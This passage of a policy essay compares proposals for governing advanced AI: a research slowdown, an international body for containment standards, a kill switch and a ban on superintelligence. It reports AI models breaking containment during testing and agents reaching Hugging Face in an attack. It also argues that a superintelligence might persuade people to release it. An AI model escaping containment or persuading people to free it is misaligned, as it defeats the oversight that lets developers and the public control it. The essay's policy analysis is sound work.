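These measures would stop, or at least delay, the route to superintelligence that most worries Hinton's co-authors, in which AI does the research faster than people can check it. They would not stop anyone from building superintelligence slowly and carefully. The British draft bill would restrict the same activity by making it a crime for AI to direct research without a person's approval. The paper's approach is more flexible and avoids having to decide which stages of an experiment need approval. But a speed limit needs an agreed measure of capability, and a company that reports its own share of automated work can choose a definition that makes the share look small.

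The paper does not specify when governments should use the brakes. This probably made it easier for people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to sign alongside a supporter of a ban, since they could agree that governments should be able to slow AI down without agreeing that they should do so now. Stan reported that OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models, so a company can evidently stop when it wants to. But OpenAI made that decision itself and can resume training whenever it chooses.

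An agreement to slow progress would face the same obstacles as an international ban. According to the paper, even the prospect of one country gaining a decisive lead could provoke a conflict, and governments should clarify how deterrence would apply so that nobody escalates by mistake.

### The October letter on containment

The letter of 13 October deals with a danger that already exists. About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, said in Riehl's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) that the drafters had consulted people in both AI and computer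 security. He said they were concerned about models breaking containment during testing.

The body would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a register of incidents, which it would eventually make public. Developers would first keep models capable of hacking isolated from outside networks and under independent oversight. Kervin (2026), in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, describes the isolation as cutting these models off from the internet by default. The signatories wanted organisations to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments worked on a formal system.

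Isolation would have addressed the cause of July's attack, because agents with no route to the internet could not have reached Hugging Face. It would also slow some research, since developers would have to train agents on copies of websites and software libraries. Nearly every leading model can now hack to some degree, and customers expect to use them online. Reuters reports that the isolation would apply "initially", so it presumably covers testing and ends once overseers are satisfied. If so, the standards for ending it would matter as much as the isolation itself.

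It is much less clear what the body could do to a developer that ignored it. Its only reported functions are setting standards and recording failures, with no mention of fines, inspections or orders to shut a model down. National governments would probably have to enforce its standards, as they do in aviation, where a United Nations agency sets safety standards and each country writes them into its own law. It is also unclear which countries would belong, how they would vote and whether companies would have seats.

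The register would also need a sensible threshold for reporting. Riehl says the letter calls for developers to report every security incident that involves a containment failure, while Reuters refers only to significant ones. Olson reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused harm, and many may not have involved containment, but a broad rule could make the few important reports hard to find among thousands of trivial ones.

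Governments gave the letter little immediate encouragement. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said four days earlier that the bloc's existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. The White House had relied on a voluntary accord in September with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord had no formal means of enforcement. Until two days before the letter came out, Washington also blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, the kind of access an international body would depend on.

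Canada was more receptive. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, had recently suggested a "technology stability board" that would regulate testing, evaluation and release, and collect incident reports. That is broader than what the scientists asked for, but so far it is only an idea.

LeCun did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential threat. He may be right about the incidents, but containment standards are meant to address engineering failures, and the British government had made a similar diagnosis in September. Someone could support the letter while rejecting all of Hinton's views on extinction.

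For the same reason, the letter's proposal should be easier for rivals to accept than a ban. A country that contains its own agents gives up little of its lead and protects its own hospitals and power stations as well as other people's. Inspectors would also find it easier to check whether a declared data centre is connected to the internet than to judge whether its researchers are working towards superintelligence, though they would still have to find the undeclared data centres.

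Containment would give much less protection against a superintelligence. People would have to communicate with the system to use it, and it might persuade them to release it or act on its behalf.

### Did Hinton change his position?

Hinton still appears to want a ban. The paper and the letter called for measures against dangers that could arrive before superintelligence, and neither included a promise that superintelligence would be safe to build once those measures were in place. On the day the letter came out, the Guardian published his warning that people would get no second chance if an AI took over.

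Signing a joint text is weak evidence of what someone would choose alone, especially when the other authors include executives of companies that want to keep building. Hinton has also signed many letters. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes another from September, in which more than 100 experts asked for independent oversight of leading AI companies. One signatory was Canada's "Godfather of AI", a nickname that usually refers to Hinton. The request is consistent with what he told senators that month about independent evaluators.

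The paper makes it harder to present Hinton as a supporter of a permanent ban. It proposes safety requirements for continued development, which implies that a developer who met them could proceed. This is compatible with the conditional prohibition he endorsed in 2025, but not with the permanent ban in the Sanders-Casar bill.

### How the proposals compare with a ban

The table uses the terms of the House bill for the kill switch, because they are more detailed than the reported terms of Kennedy's.

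| Proposal | What triggers action | Who decides | What must be measured | Must other countries agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | A system capable of catastrophic harm | The US secretary of homeland security | Training cost, revenue and signs of danger | No, for developers under American law |
| September paper | Dangerous or very fast automated research, at a level not yet set | Governments | AI's share of research and the pace of progress | Not for reporting, but probably for a long slowdown |
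| October letter | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | An international body for standards; enforcement is unclear | Hacking ability, isolation and escapes | Yes |
| Ban on superintelligence | Work towards superintelligence, or on listed precursors | Legislators in advance, then courts | Whether a system or project meets the legal definition | Not for a national ban, but yes to prevent superintelligence everywhere |

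A ban would apply before work begins, containment standards while a developer is testing a model, and a shutdown order after somebody has noticed a danger. If OpenAI had followed strict containment rules in July, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened, and a ban on superintelligence would have added little unless it also covered hacking skills.

A laboratory close to superintelligence could isolate its models, report how much of its research AI does and keep a working off switch, and still be free to finish the project. If Hinton is right that such a system could escape its developer's control, all three measures together would not be enough, and only a rule against building it would apply in time.

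Supporters of a ban nonetheless have good reasons to want the weaker measures first. A government cannot enforce a ban on automated research if it does not know how much of the research AI already does, and other countries will not trust a ban without the verification tools that the paper recommends governments develop. The risk for campaigners is that ministers adopt a kill switch, tell voters that they can always turn the machine off, and lose interest in the rest.
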